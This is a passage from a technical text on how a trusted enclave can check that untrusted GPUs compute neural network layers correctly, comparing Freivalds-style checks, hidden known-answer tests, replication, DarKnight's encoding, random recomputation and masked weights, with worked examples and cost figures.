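A check on the current step can pass even though the cache is wrong. Suppose the host changes the first value in the example from (4, 1) to (4, 2). The GPU multiplies correctly with the altered value and returns U = (25.65, 27.60), so U·w is −14.97. If the enclave uses the dot product it stored when the value first arrived, the expected result is still −11.98, and the enclave rejects U. But if it rereads the values from memory that the host controls, it also gets −14.97 and accepts U.

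VeriAttn prevents this because the enclave checks the accelerator's results against its own keys and values, which never leave its control. If the accelerator uses an old key or puts two keys in the wrong order, the exponentials are wrong, and the enclave detects them like any other error. This protection depends on the enclave reading correct data from its memory. The DDRop attack, for example, could defeat it by feeding the enclave old data.

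Sharing a cache between requests makes an undetected error last longer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied vLLM in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. vLLM stores the keys and values of a common opening, such as a system prompt, once for all requests that begin with it. They flipped single bits in the stored values. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost always still wrote coherent text, but some answers changed. In one list of examples, "Helium" became "Oxygen". Even a flip in the least significant bit changed about a third of Qwen3-8B's next 100 answers, and the effect did not fade over time.

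Their remedy is to hash each block when it enters the cache and check the hash before every reuse. This caught all 120 errors they injected and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they considered an attack by another customer on the same GPU implausible. But a hostile host can simply overwrite the block.

Against such a host, the enclave has to compute the hash itself and keep it in protected memory. It has to check the keys and values before hashing them, because the hash can't reveal an error that was already there. The enclave also has to copy the block into protected memory before comparing the hash, and then use that copy. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's version, the GPU reads the block after the comparison, so the block could change in between.

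A hash of a block's contents can't reveal that an intact block belongs to a different model. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examines shared caches that look up blocks by their text and only a rough description of the model. Two requests with the same text can then share keys and values even if they use different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customize a model. This reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64. Including the adapter and the exact weight configuration in the lookup key eliminated the unsafe reuse and changed latency by at most 0.34 milliseconds. An enclave that reuses stored blocks should tie each hash to the adapter, the exact weight configuration, the layer and all the preceding tokens, because a token's keys and values depend on all of them.

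## Hiding inputs with known answers among the real ones

Freivalds' test checks the result the enclave is about to use. An enclave can also test the accelerator itself by sending it extra inputs whose correct outputs the enclave already has. If the host can't tell these known-answer inputs from the real ones, it can't falsify real results without risking a failed test. Papers also call these inputs fingerprints or challenges.

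### Soter's procedure

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for a company that runs its private model on a customer's device. The enclave disguises the weights of most suitable layers, 80% by default, and sends those layers to the GPU. It then has to check whether the GPU computes them correctly.

Repeating the same few tests would not work, because the host sees everything the enclave sends and would soon recognize them. Computing the answer to a new test in the enclave takes up to 30 times as long as on the GPU. Soter therefore makes new tests out of old ones:

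1. During setup, the enclave draws ten random inputs for each layer that it will send out, computes their outputs itself and stores the ten pairs.
2. For each test, it picks some of the pairs at random and draws a random coefficient for each.
3. It adds up the chosen inputs, multiplied by their coefficients, to get a new test input. The same sum of the stored outputs gives the expected output.
4. It sends the test input to the GPU along with the real input, in random order.
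5. It compares the GPU's output for the test with the expected output. If they differ, it stops and repeats the setup.

The enclave runs a test every time it passes data to the GPU, so a single answer involves many tests.

The third step works because the layers are linear. For example, if the layer's weight matrix W has rows (1, 4) and (2, −1), the enclave might have stored the input (1, 1) with its output (3, 3) and the input (2, 0) with its output (2, 8). With the coefficients 3 and −1, the test input is 3·(1, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 3), and the expected output is 3·(3, 3) − (2, 8) = (7, 1). Multiplying (1, 3) by W gives the same output, but the enclave can compute it from the stored pairs without using W.

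In a layer this small, the shortcut takes more multiplications than computing the product, but in a large layer it takes far fewer. For the matrix in Llama 3 8B with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, combining ten stored pairs takes 184,320 multiplications, about 320 times fewer than the 58.7 million for the full product.

Shen and colleagues say that the shortcut works for every operation that commutes with scaling, including ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. This is a mistake, because ReLU commutes with scaling by a positive number but not with addition, so an honest GPU would fail a test built this way. By their count, only 18 of the 41 suitable operations in the image classifier VGG19 are linear. The tests can cover those 18, but not the ReLUs or a series of layers with a ReLU in the middle that the GPU computes without returning to the enclave.

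### What a passed test establishes

If the host changes the −1 in the GPU's copy of W to 0, the real input (2, 3) gives (8, 8) instead of (8, 5), and the test input (1, 3) gives (7, 4) instead of (7, 1). The enclave detects the wrong test output and stops. A changed weight alters the output unless the matching entry of the input is 0, so a GPU that uses damaged weights for both real and test inputs will almost always fail its first test.

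Now suppose the host leaves the weights alone and edits one result, returning (9, 4) for the real input and the correct (7, 1) for the test input. The known answer matches, so the enclave passes (9, 4) to the next layer. Freivalds' test would have rejected (9, 4) for nearly every check vector, because it uses the returned numbers themselves. A match on the test input confirms that one result, and is evidence about the real results only if the host can't tell which input is the test.

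### The chance of catching a selective host

Let the enclave send B real inputs and one test, and let the host alter j of the B + 1 outputs. If the host has no idea which one is the test, the test is equally likely to be any of them, so the enclave catches the host with probability

j/(B + 1).

The host does best to alter one output at a time. If it does this in n batches, and the enclave makes and places each test independently, the host escapes every time with probability

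(B/(B + 1))ⁿ.

| Real inputs per test | Chance of catching one alteration | Chance that ten alterations all escape | Alterations needed before the chance of escape falls below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 9 | 10% | 35% | 66 |
| 99 | 1% | 90% | 688 |

Soter sends one test input with each real input, so the enclave catches a single alteration half the time. The chance that ten alterations all go undetected is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

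A host is unlikely to escape detection over ten alterations, but users can receive wrong results before it is caught. A host that keeps altering one output per batch gets B wrong results accepted, on average, before it fails a test. For Soter, that average is one, which may be all the host wants. The host needs to alter only one output of one layer, so under the first section's definition of integrity, the probability of a wrong answer can be as high as 1/2, compared with Slalom's bound of 1 in 22 billion.

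Adding tests only slowly reduces the host's chance of cheating undetected. With m tests for each real input, the host picks the real one with probability 1/(m + 1). To match Slalom's soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the enclave would need about a trillion tests per real input.

Known-answer inputs are effective against a host that has to cheat often. If a host saved computation by making up the result for one vector in each of just 100 pairs out of 10,000, it would escape detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A host that swapped in a model that needs less computation for all inputs would probably fail the first test. The method is therefore better suited to detecting cost-cutting or faulty hardware than a single falsified answer, as long as the host can't recognize the tests.

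### Soter's measurements

Shen and colleagues ran Soter on a server with an SGX processor and an Nvidia 2080 Ti GPU, using six networks: four image classifiers, a small fully connected network and a Transformer. Checking took 9.6 to 11.8% of the time per input, or 74 of 760 milliseconds for the Transformer, the slowest network. Even with the checks, Soter reduced latency by up to 72.6% compared with running the whole network in the enclave.

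In an experiment with 10,000 attacks that randomly changed the weights on the GPU, the enclave detected every attack, 99.9% of them with fewer than ten tests, and raised no false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many honest results the enclave checked or how much rounding error the comparison allows.

The 99.9% also appears in the paper as the result of a theoretical analysis, but the paper doesn't print one. The number is probably 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, which is 99.90%, the chance of catching a host that alters one output of each pair ten times. (Nine tests would give 99.80%, so "within ten", the wording elsewhere in the paper, fits better than "fewer than ten".)

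The experiment used random changes to the weights, so the host never chose which outputs to alter. Such changes affect real and test inputs alike, so the first test of an altered layer should have caught nearly every attack. Some unexpectedly took longer, perhaps because the changes were at first too small to exceed the rounding allowance, or because the count included tests of layers that were still intact. The 10,000 detections are good evidence that Soter detects damaged weights, but almost no evidence about whether it can catch a host that tries to leave the tests alone, which is the threat that hiding the tests is meant to address.

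### Why the tests must look like real inputs

The formula j/(B + 1) assumes that the host can only guess which input is the test. Suppose instead that, given one real input and one test, the host can identify the test with probability g. If it alters the output for the input it believes is real, it escapes detection with probability g. If g is 0.9, ten such alterations all go undetected 35% of the time. If g is 1, the host can falsify every real result and pass every test.

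Hiding inputs with known answers is demanding because the host must be unable to tell them from the real ones, even with the best method it could find. Freivalds' test needs only a secret check vector, so it doesn't require this disguise.

Real inputs have structure that random test inputs lack. After a ReLU, for example, they contain no negative numbers and usually many zeros. The host can also identify tests from what it has already seen. In Slalom without masks, the host has just returned y, so it can apply ReLU to y and compute the next real input. Any other vector that arrived with that input would have to be a test.

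Soter partly addresses this by having the enclave always compute the first two operations itself, so the host never knows the first input that reaches the GPU, even if it knows the user's query. As evidence that the tests blend in, Shen and colleagues measured the distances between randomly sampled test inputs. When the tests were new combinations each time, the distances followed the same kind of bell curve as for normal inputs, while a fixed set of tests produced a visibly different pattern. But two sets of vectors can have similar distances and still differ in other ways that a host could detect.

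Saini and colleagues found that a host can tell test inputs built from a small fixed set apart from real ones, which voids the guarantee. They showed this on a simulation of Soter's protocol, with normally distributed random numbers in place of a real network's values. This leaves some doubt about how well the attack would work on a running system, but the weakness comes from reusing the stored inputs, so a designer should treat the check as broken.

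The finding also affects *TSQP* (2025), a system by Sun, Xiong and colleagues for quantized networks on phones and other edge devices. According to Saini and colleagues, it uses the same mechanism as Soter, in which the enclave stores a fixed set of inputs with their outputs and sends random combinations of them among the real data. Quantization in general makes results easier to compare, because whole numbers can match exactly, but it may make the tests harder to disguise. A combination of 8-bit inputs often doesn't fit in 8 bits (for example, 3 × 100 is 300, which is too large), so the designer has to bring the tests back into the normal range without losing the linearity that gives the expected output.

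### Fresh tests and their price

The direct fix is for the enclave to draw a new random input for every test, so there is no stored set for the host to learn about. The enclave can also hide the structure of the real inputs by adding a fresh random mask to each one, modulo a prime, as Slalom does to protect the user's data. Real inputs and uniformly random tests then both look uniformly random to the host, so it can only guess which inputs are tests.

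But the enclave then has to multiply the new input by the full weight matrix to get the expected output. Saini and colleagues timed this multiplication on a single thread in an SGX enclave, for the same Llama 3 8B matrix. It took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, compared with 0.23 milliseconds for combining ten stored vectors. Over the model's 32 layers, this comes to more than two seconds per token. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they estimated almost a second per layer.

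These measurements were for masks, but the arithmetic is the same for tests, because both require a product with the weights. In the complete masking system, fresh randomness increased the time to the first token of a reply to a 128-token prompt from 3.6 to 187 seconds. With eight requests at a time, throughput fell from 18.6 to 0.5 tokens a second.

Storing more inputs would help only a little, because the tests would still come from a fixed set, and memory limits the size of that set. In the masking system, an enclave with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 stored vectors per layer of Llama 3 8B, even if it holds no other data. Replacing the set regularly would limit how long the host can study it, but each new stored input requires another full multiplication.

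A device that sits idle for much of the day could prepare fresh tests in advance. At 70 milliseconds per layer, it could prepare tests for about 1,600 tokens in an hour, covering one matrix in each of the 32 layers. At four bytes per number, the tests would take up 3.8 GB. The device would need more time and space for the other matrices, and about twice as much again if it also had to prepare the masks.

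Fresh tests are worthwhile only if the enclave has idle time in which to prepare them. Computing the answer to a test takes the enclave as long as computing the user's result. If it sends one fresh test with every real input, it could instead compute the real output itself and be certain of the result, rather than have a 50% chance of catching an error. Using one test for every 99 real inputs makes the work manageable, but the enclave then catches a single alteration only 1% of the time. It could do slightly better by waiting for 99 real results and recomputing one at random, without having to disguise a test.

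The precomputed form of Freivalds' test avoids the whole problem, because it has no hidden inputs. For the same matrix, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Multiplications in the enclave per real input | Numbers the enclave needs to hold | Chance that one wrong result passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test made from ten stored pairs | 184,320 | 184,320 | 1/2 if the host can't recognize the test, 1 if it can |
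| One fresh test | 58.7 million | 58.7 million (the weights) | 1/2 if the host can't recognize the test |
| Precomputed check with two check vectors | 36,864 | 36,864 | about 1 in a trillion |

The precomputed check uses a fifth as much arithmetic and memory as Soter's method. It adds no work for the GPU, whereas one test per real input doubles the number of products and the traffic. However, the one-in-a-trillion figure requires whole-number arithmetic.

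There is little reason to choose known-answer inputs for linear layers with fixed weights. Their remaining advantage is that they also work for nonlinear computations. The enclave can use them to test a ReLU, an attention step or an entire network, as long as it gets the expected output by running the computation rather than by combining old answers.

### Testing a whole model between uses

A test of an entire network can check that a device still holds the right model. Some early versions used fixed inputs. One of these, AID (2021), selects inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the weights is likely to change the answer. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustSeed* that an attacker who obtains these inputs can return the right answers. A fixed set of tests for a single layer has the same weakness.

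TrustSeed makes the answer to its test unpredictable rather than hiding the test. A trusted server sends a random token to the device and a secret random seed only to the device's enclave. The enclave uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and change them. The device then runs the altered model once on the token. The enclave hashes the values from the last hidden layer together with the output probabilities, signs the hash and returns it. The server compares it with the hash from its own copy of the model, altered in the same way. Afterwards the enclave reverses the changes.

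Without the temporary changes to the weights, an attacker with a clean copy of the model could work out the answers in advance. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that altering about 700 weights changed around 30% of the output bits, and that altering more made little further difference. Completely unrelated outputs would differ in 50% of their bits.

The TrustSeed experiments then flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The test detected a single flip about 70% of the time and seven flips every time. This is roughly what we would expect if each flip had an independent 30% chance of escaping detection, since all seven would then escape only about once in 4,600 trials (0.3⁷). One likely reason for the misses is that a single token uses only part of a model. It looks up just one row of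 the table that turns tokens into vectors, so damage to the other rows may not affect the output. TrustSeed also detected all the deliberate attacks in the evaluation, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the input.

The obvious alternative is to hash all the weights, which detects any change to the copy that the device hashes. TrustSeed was 7 to 30 times faster than this on two small Nvidia Jetson computers, and up to 127 times faster on a desktop with an RTX 3090 GPU. But unlike a hash of the weights, TrustSeed's hash requires the server and the device to get floating-point results that are identical to the last bit, so a server that checks many kinds of device might need a reference machine for each.

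The larger problem for an enclave with a hostile host is that the host knows when a test is taking place. It could use the correct weights for the test and different ones for the next customer. It could also try to copy the temporary changes from the altered weights to a clean model kept elsewhere. Alsharkawy and colleagues expect this to take so long that the server would detect the delay, so security depends on the speed of the attacker's hardware. Even an honest pass applies only to the moment of the test. TrustSeed can detect a model that has been damaged or poisoned since the last check, but it does not examine the answers users receive between checks.

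## Computing the result more than once

An enclave can also compare several computations of the same result. It can give the same work to more than one accelerator, mix the inputs so that the outputs must be consistent with each other, or recompute a random sample of the results itself. None of these methods needs hidden tests, but agreement between two results is evidence of correctness only if at least one of them came from an honest source.

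### The same work on several accelerators

In the simplest version, the enclave sends x to two accelerators and accepts y if both return it. Honest accelerators always agree in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they may round differently, so the enclave needs a tolerance. A wrong result passes only if both accelerators return it. The enclave does no multiplications and needs neither the weights nor any setup. The method also works for softmax or a whole network, but it takes twice the accelerator time.

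Replication catches most hardware faults, because two devices rarely make the same random error. It misses faults in anything the devices share. If both load their weights from one damaged file, they will produce the same wrong results. Running the work twice on one GPU has the same weakness, since a damaged weight in its memory affects both runs.

A hostile host controls every accelerator in its machine and can return the same false result from each. Using accelerators with different owners helps only if the owners don't collude, and collusion is easy because every accelerator receives the same x. The owners can agree in advance to run the same model that needs less compute, without communicating again. The data must also be sent to each owner over a network. At 1 gigabit per second, VGG16's 91 MB per image would take 0.7 seconds per accelerator.

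If the two results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The usual remedy is to add a third accelerator and take a majority vote, which gives the correct result as long as two of the three accelerators return it. The enclave can identify a wrong result with less work by computing one entry where the two differ. For the layer whose weight matrix W has rows (1, 4) and (2, −1), with the input (2, 3), suppose one accelerator returns (8, 5) and the other returns (9, 4). The enclave computes the first entry, 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, which shows that (9, 4) is wrong. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, computing one entry takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the whole product. The enclave needs a correct copy of only the column of W used to compute that entry.

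If one of the two accelerators is honest, the enclave can now accept (8, 5). The same method works with r accelerators if at least one is honest. Each time the enclave settles a disagreement, it eliminates at least one faulty accelerator, so after at most r − 1 disagreements the remaining results all agree and are correct.

### How DarKnight mixes its inputs

Replication shows the input to every accelerator. Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *DarKnight*, describe a system that hides the inputs from the GPUs and checks a whole group of them with one extra product. For a group of K inputs, it handles each linear layer as follows:

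1. The enclave converts the inputs to whole numbers modulo the prime 2²⁵ − 39 and draws a random noise vector r.
2. It makes K + 1 encoded inputs. Each is a sum of the K inputs and r, multiplied by secret random coefficients.
3. It makes one more encoded input in the same way, for the check.
4. It sends each encoded input to a different GPU, which multiplies it by W.
5. The outputs give K + 2 equations in K + 1 unknowns, which are the K wanted results and rW. The enclave solves the equations in two ways, leaving out a different one each time, and compares the solutions.
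6. If the solutions agree, it discards rW, computes the activation functions and moves on to the next layer.

With K = 1, there are three GPUs. Suppose the input x is (2, 3), the noise r is (1, 1), and the enclave chooses these combinations:

| GPU | Encoded input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + r = (3, 4) | (11, 8) |
| 2 | x + 2r = (4, 5) | (14, 11) |
| 3 | 2x + r = (5, 7) | (19, 13) |

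Doubling the first output and subtracting the second cancels the noise and gives xW = (22 − 14, 16 − 11) = (8, 5). Subtracting the first output from the third also gives (8, 5), so the two solutions match and the enclave accepts the result. If GPU 2 alone returned a wrong output, the first solution would change and the second would not. An error from GPU 1 or GPU 3 alone would also make the solutions differ.

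A group of K inputs takes K + 2 products, while sending every input to two accelerators takes 2K. With K = 4, that is six products instead of eight. With K = 1, it is three instead of two, but sending the input to two accelerators doesn't hide it.

### What agreement proves

Hashemi and colleagues assume attackers have taken over some of a cloud provider's machines, but they don't assume the whole provider is hostile. The attackers may use the compromised GPUs to try to read the inputs and to return false results. DarKnight does not hide the weights from the GPUs. Hashemi and colleagues claim the enclave can detect wrong results even if all but one of the GPUs misbehave.

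This is true with very high probability as long as the coefficients stay secret. Suppose GPUs 1 and 2 collude and GPU 3 is honest. If they knew the coefficients, GPU 1 could add (1, 0) to its output and GPU 2 could add (3, 0), giving (12, 8) and (17, 11). Both solutions would then be (7, 5), and the enclave would accept a wrong result. But the 3-to-1 ratio between these errors depends on the encoded input that only GPU 3 has seen, so the other two have to guess it. With DarKnight's prime, they would guess correctly about once in 34 million tries.

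The check requires one honest GPU. Suppose all three GPUs use the same wrong matrix W′, with rows (1, 4) and (2, 0). They return (11, 12), (14, 16) and (19, 20). The first solution is 2·(11, 12) − (14, 16) = (8, 8), and the second is (19, 20) − (11, 12) = (8, 8). The solutions agree, but the correct result is (8, 5).

The same thing happens with any W′. The enclave solves the equations by combining the outputs, using coefficients that would recover x from the encoded inputs. If every output is an encoded input times W′, this combination gives xW′, whichever equation the enclave leaves out. Agreement between the results shows only that the outputs are consistent with a single matrix, which may not be W.

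This doesn't require the GPUs to have the coefficients or communicate with each other. If the host supplies the weights to all of them, altering one file is enough. The paper's claim still holds because it assumes that one GPU behaves correctly, but that GPU must also have the correct weights, and a host that controls the whole machine can ensure that no GPU has them.

In an earlier version of the system, described in *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020), the enclave sent all the encoded inputs to a single GPU, and the attacker had full control of the machine outside the enclave. *DarKnight* claimed that the check would detect any change larger than the rounding error, but a GPU with the wrong weights would always pass it.

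DarKnight's extra product is very similar to Tramèr and Boneh's batch test, except that another GPU computes it instead of the enclave. If the enclave computed the product, it would always have one honest result to compare with, but it would have to compute a full product for each group.

### Collusion limits and measured speed

DarKnight tolerates less collusion when hiding the inputs. GPUs 1 and 2 in the example could cancel the noise by computing 2·(3, 4) − (4, 5) = (2, 3). They would have to find the right combination, but there are only about 34 million to try, and they could recognize the right one because real data usually looks different from noise. Hiding the inputs from M colluding GPUs takes M noise vectors, so a system that also checks the results needs at least K + M + 1 GPUs. For groups of K = 4 inputs, this means six GPUs if none collude and seven if two do.

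Hashemi and colleagues tested the 2021 version on an Intel processor with SGX and Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. With four images per group and no check, VGG16 ran 15 times as fast as in the enclave alone. With three images per group and the check, it ran about 13 times as fast, or 1.45 times the speed of Slalom with its own check. DarKnight was faster than Slalom partly because it gets rW from the GPUs, while Slalom has to fetch and decrypt a precomputed rW for each mask. Groups of more than four images were slower because they overflowed SGX's memory.

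DarKnight can also hide the inputs during training, where Slalom's precomputed masks don't work because the weights keep changing. DarKnight trained models on average 6.5 times as fast as the enclave alone. But the timed runs sent two images to three GPUs, which leaves no extra encoded input for the check, so this figure doesn't include the time the check would take. Three unprotected GPUs were 24 to 41 times as fast as DarKnight. In a version that did not overlap the steps, the GPUs' arithmetic took 4% of VGG16's training time, and most of the rest was spent on work inside the enclave and on moving data.

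When the two solutions differ, the enclave can't tell which GPU is at fault. Hashemi and colleagues leave correction for later work and suggest repeating the computation on another GPU. One more encoded input would let the enclave locate a single faulty GPU, because the remaining equations would be consistent only when the enclave left out that GPU's output.

### Recomputing a random sample

An enclave can always trust its own results, but it is too slow to recompute everything. Instead, it can recompute each result with probability p (here a checking rate, not a prime). It should make this choice only after the result has arrived, so that the host can't cheat selectively. A wrong result escapes with probability 1 − p, and m wrong results all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵐ if the choices are independent. The enclave therefore detects at least one of them with probability

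1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

| Checking rate p | 1 wrong result | 10 wrong results | 100 wrong results | Wrong results needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 459 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 21 |

As with known-answer inputs, a host that alters only one answer usually escapes detection. If the enclave checks 5% of answers, that host escapes 95% of the time, and even a host that alters every answer gets 19 accepted, on average, before the enclave detects one.

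The enclave can sample whole answers or single layers. At a sampling rate of p, both methods take the same amount of work and detect a change to one layer of one answer with probability p. Sampling layers is much better at detecting a host that runs a different model, because every layer is then wrong. With 50 layers and a sampling rate of 5%, the enclave would detect the substitution within a single answer 92% of the time.

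The enclave's speed limits the fraction of results it can check. If it takes ten times as long as the accelerator to compute a result, it can recompute at most 10% of the results without falling behind. For a linear layer, Freivalds' test can replace the full recomputation and allow the enclave to check a larger fraction.

### GOAT and private training

Auditing a random sample of outsourced work is an old idea. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) applies it to training a neural network with an enclave and an untrusted GPU. At each training step, the GPU processes a small batch of examples and returns a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. The enclave updates the weights and chooses some steps at random to recompute later, while the GPU continues training. The enclave signs the finished model only if it has found no errors.

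A single altered gradient could ruin a model or plant a backdoor if its size were unlimited. GOAT therefore clips gradients to a narrow range, so an attacker has to alter many steps and becomes easier to detect. In tests on three image datasets, backdoor attacks that altered randomly chosen steps failed, and more persistent attacks had to alter many steps. With a suitable learning rate, clipping had little effect on the accuracy of honest training. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely in the enclave.

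One of their examples holds only for long runs. They say that if a host alters five steps in every 100,000, checking 10% of the steps detects the tampering with a probability of more than 99.9%. That probability requires at least 66 altered steps, which at this rate means a run of at least 1.3 million steps. In a run of 100,000 steps with five altered, the enclave would detect the tampering 41% of the time.

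*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to check differentially private training, which clips the gradient from each example and adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's data. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. The enclave adds the noise itself, but only after the GPU has sent a clipped gradient that it can no longer change. The enclave then decides at random whether to check that gradient.

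If the enclave recomputes 10% of training steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 altered steps. On language tasks, checking at this rate added 4.4 to 14.9% to the training time. Checking 15% of steps added 11.7 to 30.2%, probably because the enclave could not recompute that many steps without delaying the GPU. Training entirely in the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, so the enclave can recompute only about one step in eight or nine in the time the GPU takes to run them all.

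Ge and colleagues accept that fewer than 50 altered steps may go undetected. In their main tests, which used attacks designed to make the model more accurate, 50 altered steps improved it by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. But the paper's worst-case bound allows the privacy loss to grow by a factor of hundreds when an attack aims to expose one person's data. The 50-step threshold is therefore reasonable against a company that wants a better model, but not against one that wants to extract someone's data.

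### Detection after the answer

Delayed checks suit training because the enclave can withhold its certificate until it finishes them. During inference, a user usually wants an answer immediately. Clipping also can't limit the damage from tampering, because one altered result can change the whole answer.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which lets a customer audit both fine-tuning and inference afterwards. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and divides its layers into blocks. It stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change the values later. The customer then picks some blocks at random, and an enclave on the provider's side recomputes them from the stored inputs. The enclave only has to fit one block in memory at a time, and the customer never sees the weights.

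For Llama 3.1 8B, recording added 4 to 14% to the 0.34 seconds an inference request normally took, and verification took 6 to 13 seconds. By then the customer may already have acted on the answer. An enclave could hold back the sampled answers until it had checked them, but most altered answers would be outside the sample and be sent immediately.

If the sample misses a wrong block, checking later blocks won't reveal the error, because they compute correctly on the wrong input. If the customer later detects cheating, she has to check older answers directly. She can do this using the stored values, which take up only about 1 to 4 MB per request for this model.

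In Jin and colleagues' tests, the chance of detecting an attack depended heavily on how many blocks it touched. When an attacker changed only one block during fine-tuning, checking half of all the blocks gave only a 50% chance of detecting it. Poisoned training data can also affect just a few blocks, but they are always the ones that receive the input. In one configuration, checking 20% of all blocks detected the poisoning 36% of the time, while half as many checks, all on input blocks, detected it 98% of the time. A customer can therefore gain a lot by concentrating her checks on the attack she fears most, as long as the provider doesn't know which one that is.

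AFTUNE also accepts results that match within a tolerance. For inference in bfloat16, some harmful changes were no larger than ordinary rounding differences, so Jin and colleagues recommend using at least FP32.

### Costs and finding the faulty device

The methods compare as follows for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The amounts of computation are averages per input, and the probabilities assume exact arithmetic.

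| Method | Products on the accelerators | Multiplications in the enclave | Chance that a wrong result passes | What a mismatch reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accelerators | 2 | none | 0 if one is honest | At least one is faulty, and 4,096 more multiplications identify one |
| Three accelerators with a vote | 3 | none | 0 if two are honest | The correct result and the faulty accelerator, if two are honest |
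| DarKnight with K = 4 | 1.5 | about 56,000 | about 1 in 34 million if one is honest | Some output in the group is wrong |
| Recomputing 5% of results | 1 | about 840,000 | 95% | The correct result and the faulty accelerator |

Recomputing a sample is the only one of these methods that works when the host controls every accelerator, because the enclave computes the correct result itself, but it corrects only the results in the sample. Replication and DarKnight can catch a single wrong result, but only if the host can't corrupt all the accelerators or the weights they share. The precomputed form of Freivalds' test doesn't depend on an honest accelerator and takes 16,384 multiplications with two check vectors. The enclave therefore has little reason to compute anything twice for linear layers with fixed weights.

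## Checking results while the weights stay hidden

Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh) masks only the inputs and leaves the weights visible to the host. This suits a cloud company that runs its own model, but when a company's private model runs on a customer's device, the customer is the host and can see the weights.

Freivalds' test works for any matrix, so the enclave can give the GPU a masked matrix M in place of the weight matrix W, check the product with M, and then remove the mask.

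### Checking a masked product

The layer's weight matrix W has rows (1, 4) and (2, −1). To mask it, the enclave multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps the columns. The result M has rows (8, 3) and (−2, 6). The enclave gives M to the GPU and keeps the two scale factors and the column order secret. For the check vector s = (5, 9), it also stores Ms = (67, 44).

For the input x = (2, 3), modulo 101:

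1. The GPU returns xM = (10, 24).
2. The enclave computes 10·5 + 24·9 = 266 and 2·67 + 3·44 = 266. Both are 64 modulo 101, so it accepts.
3. It swaps the two entries back and divides them by 3 and 2, which gives the correct output (8, 5).

If the host returned (12, 24), the enclave would get 74 instead of 64 and stop. Without the check, it would unmask the result to (8, 6) and continue.

Masking doesn't change the soundness error or the number of multiplications in the check, but removing the mask adds one multiplication per output. The scales can be any nonzero numbers modulo p, because you can divide by any of them. For example, dividing by 3 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 34. The masked numbers can wrap around, as long as the unmasked ones stay in range.

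In floating point, unmasking also changes the size of errors. If a column's scale is 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the masked result becomes an error of 2 in the output. The enclave can divide each entry of s by the matching scale so that the tolerance applies to the unmasked error. The verdicts then reveal a little about the scales, which is another reason to stop at the first rejection.

Masking the weights doesn't keep them secret if the host can see the values that pass between layers. *SLIP-SEC* points out that a host with both the input and the output of a layer can solve linear equations for the weights after enough queries. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give the two rows of W directly. An activation function such as ReLU hides the negative outputs, but the host would still see the positive ones.

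The enclave therefore has to mask the inputs too, with a random vector r as in Slalom. With r = (1, 1), it sends (3, 4), and the GPU returns (16, 33). The enclave checks this result against the vector it sent, and the check passes because 16·5 + 33·9 and 3·67 + 4·44 both equal 377. It then subtracts rM = (6, 9) to get (10, 24) and unmasks as before.

*SLIP-SEC* describes a protocol of this kind, but it hides the weights by withholding part of them instead of disguising them. The protocol splits each weight matrix into a sum of two matrices. The trusted side keeps the one with the most important components, and the host gets the remainder in plain form. If the trusted side kept ten components of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, its share would take 81,920 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the whole layer. The host multiplies the masked input by the remainder, and the trusted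 side checks the result with precomputed vectors before removing the mask.

Masked weights also make it easier to recover from a failed check. The enclave can draw a new s, read M back from the host, check M's hash and compute the new Ms without decrypting W again.

### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check means the GPU almost certainly multiplied by the masked matrix M. As with plain weights, it doesn't show that W came from the agreed model. If the host altered W before setup, the enclave would mask the altered matrix and accept every result computed correctly with it.

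Preventing this requires a trusted setup. In Soter, the enclave first proves by attestation which program it runs, and the model's owner then sends it a decryption key. The enclave loads the encrypted model layer by layer, decrypts it and masks the weights before they reach the GPU. Shen and colleagues assume that the owner supplies the correct model. The enclave should also compare the decrypted weights with a hash from the owner, because some forms of encryption don't reveal tampering. It should compute Ms from the same copy of the weights that it masks.

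A passed check also doesn't mean that M hides W. If a programming error left the weights unmasked, M would equal W and every correct result would still pass. Even the mask in the example is weak. The first column of M, (8, −2), points in the same direction as the second column of W, (4, −1), because scaling changes a column's length but not its direction. An attacker with a similar model could match the columns by direction and undo the swap. This is a realistic danger because many private models are adapted from public ones.

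### What the host learns from the check

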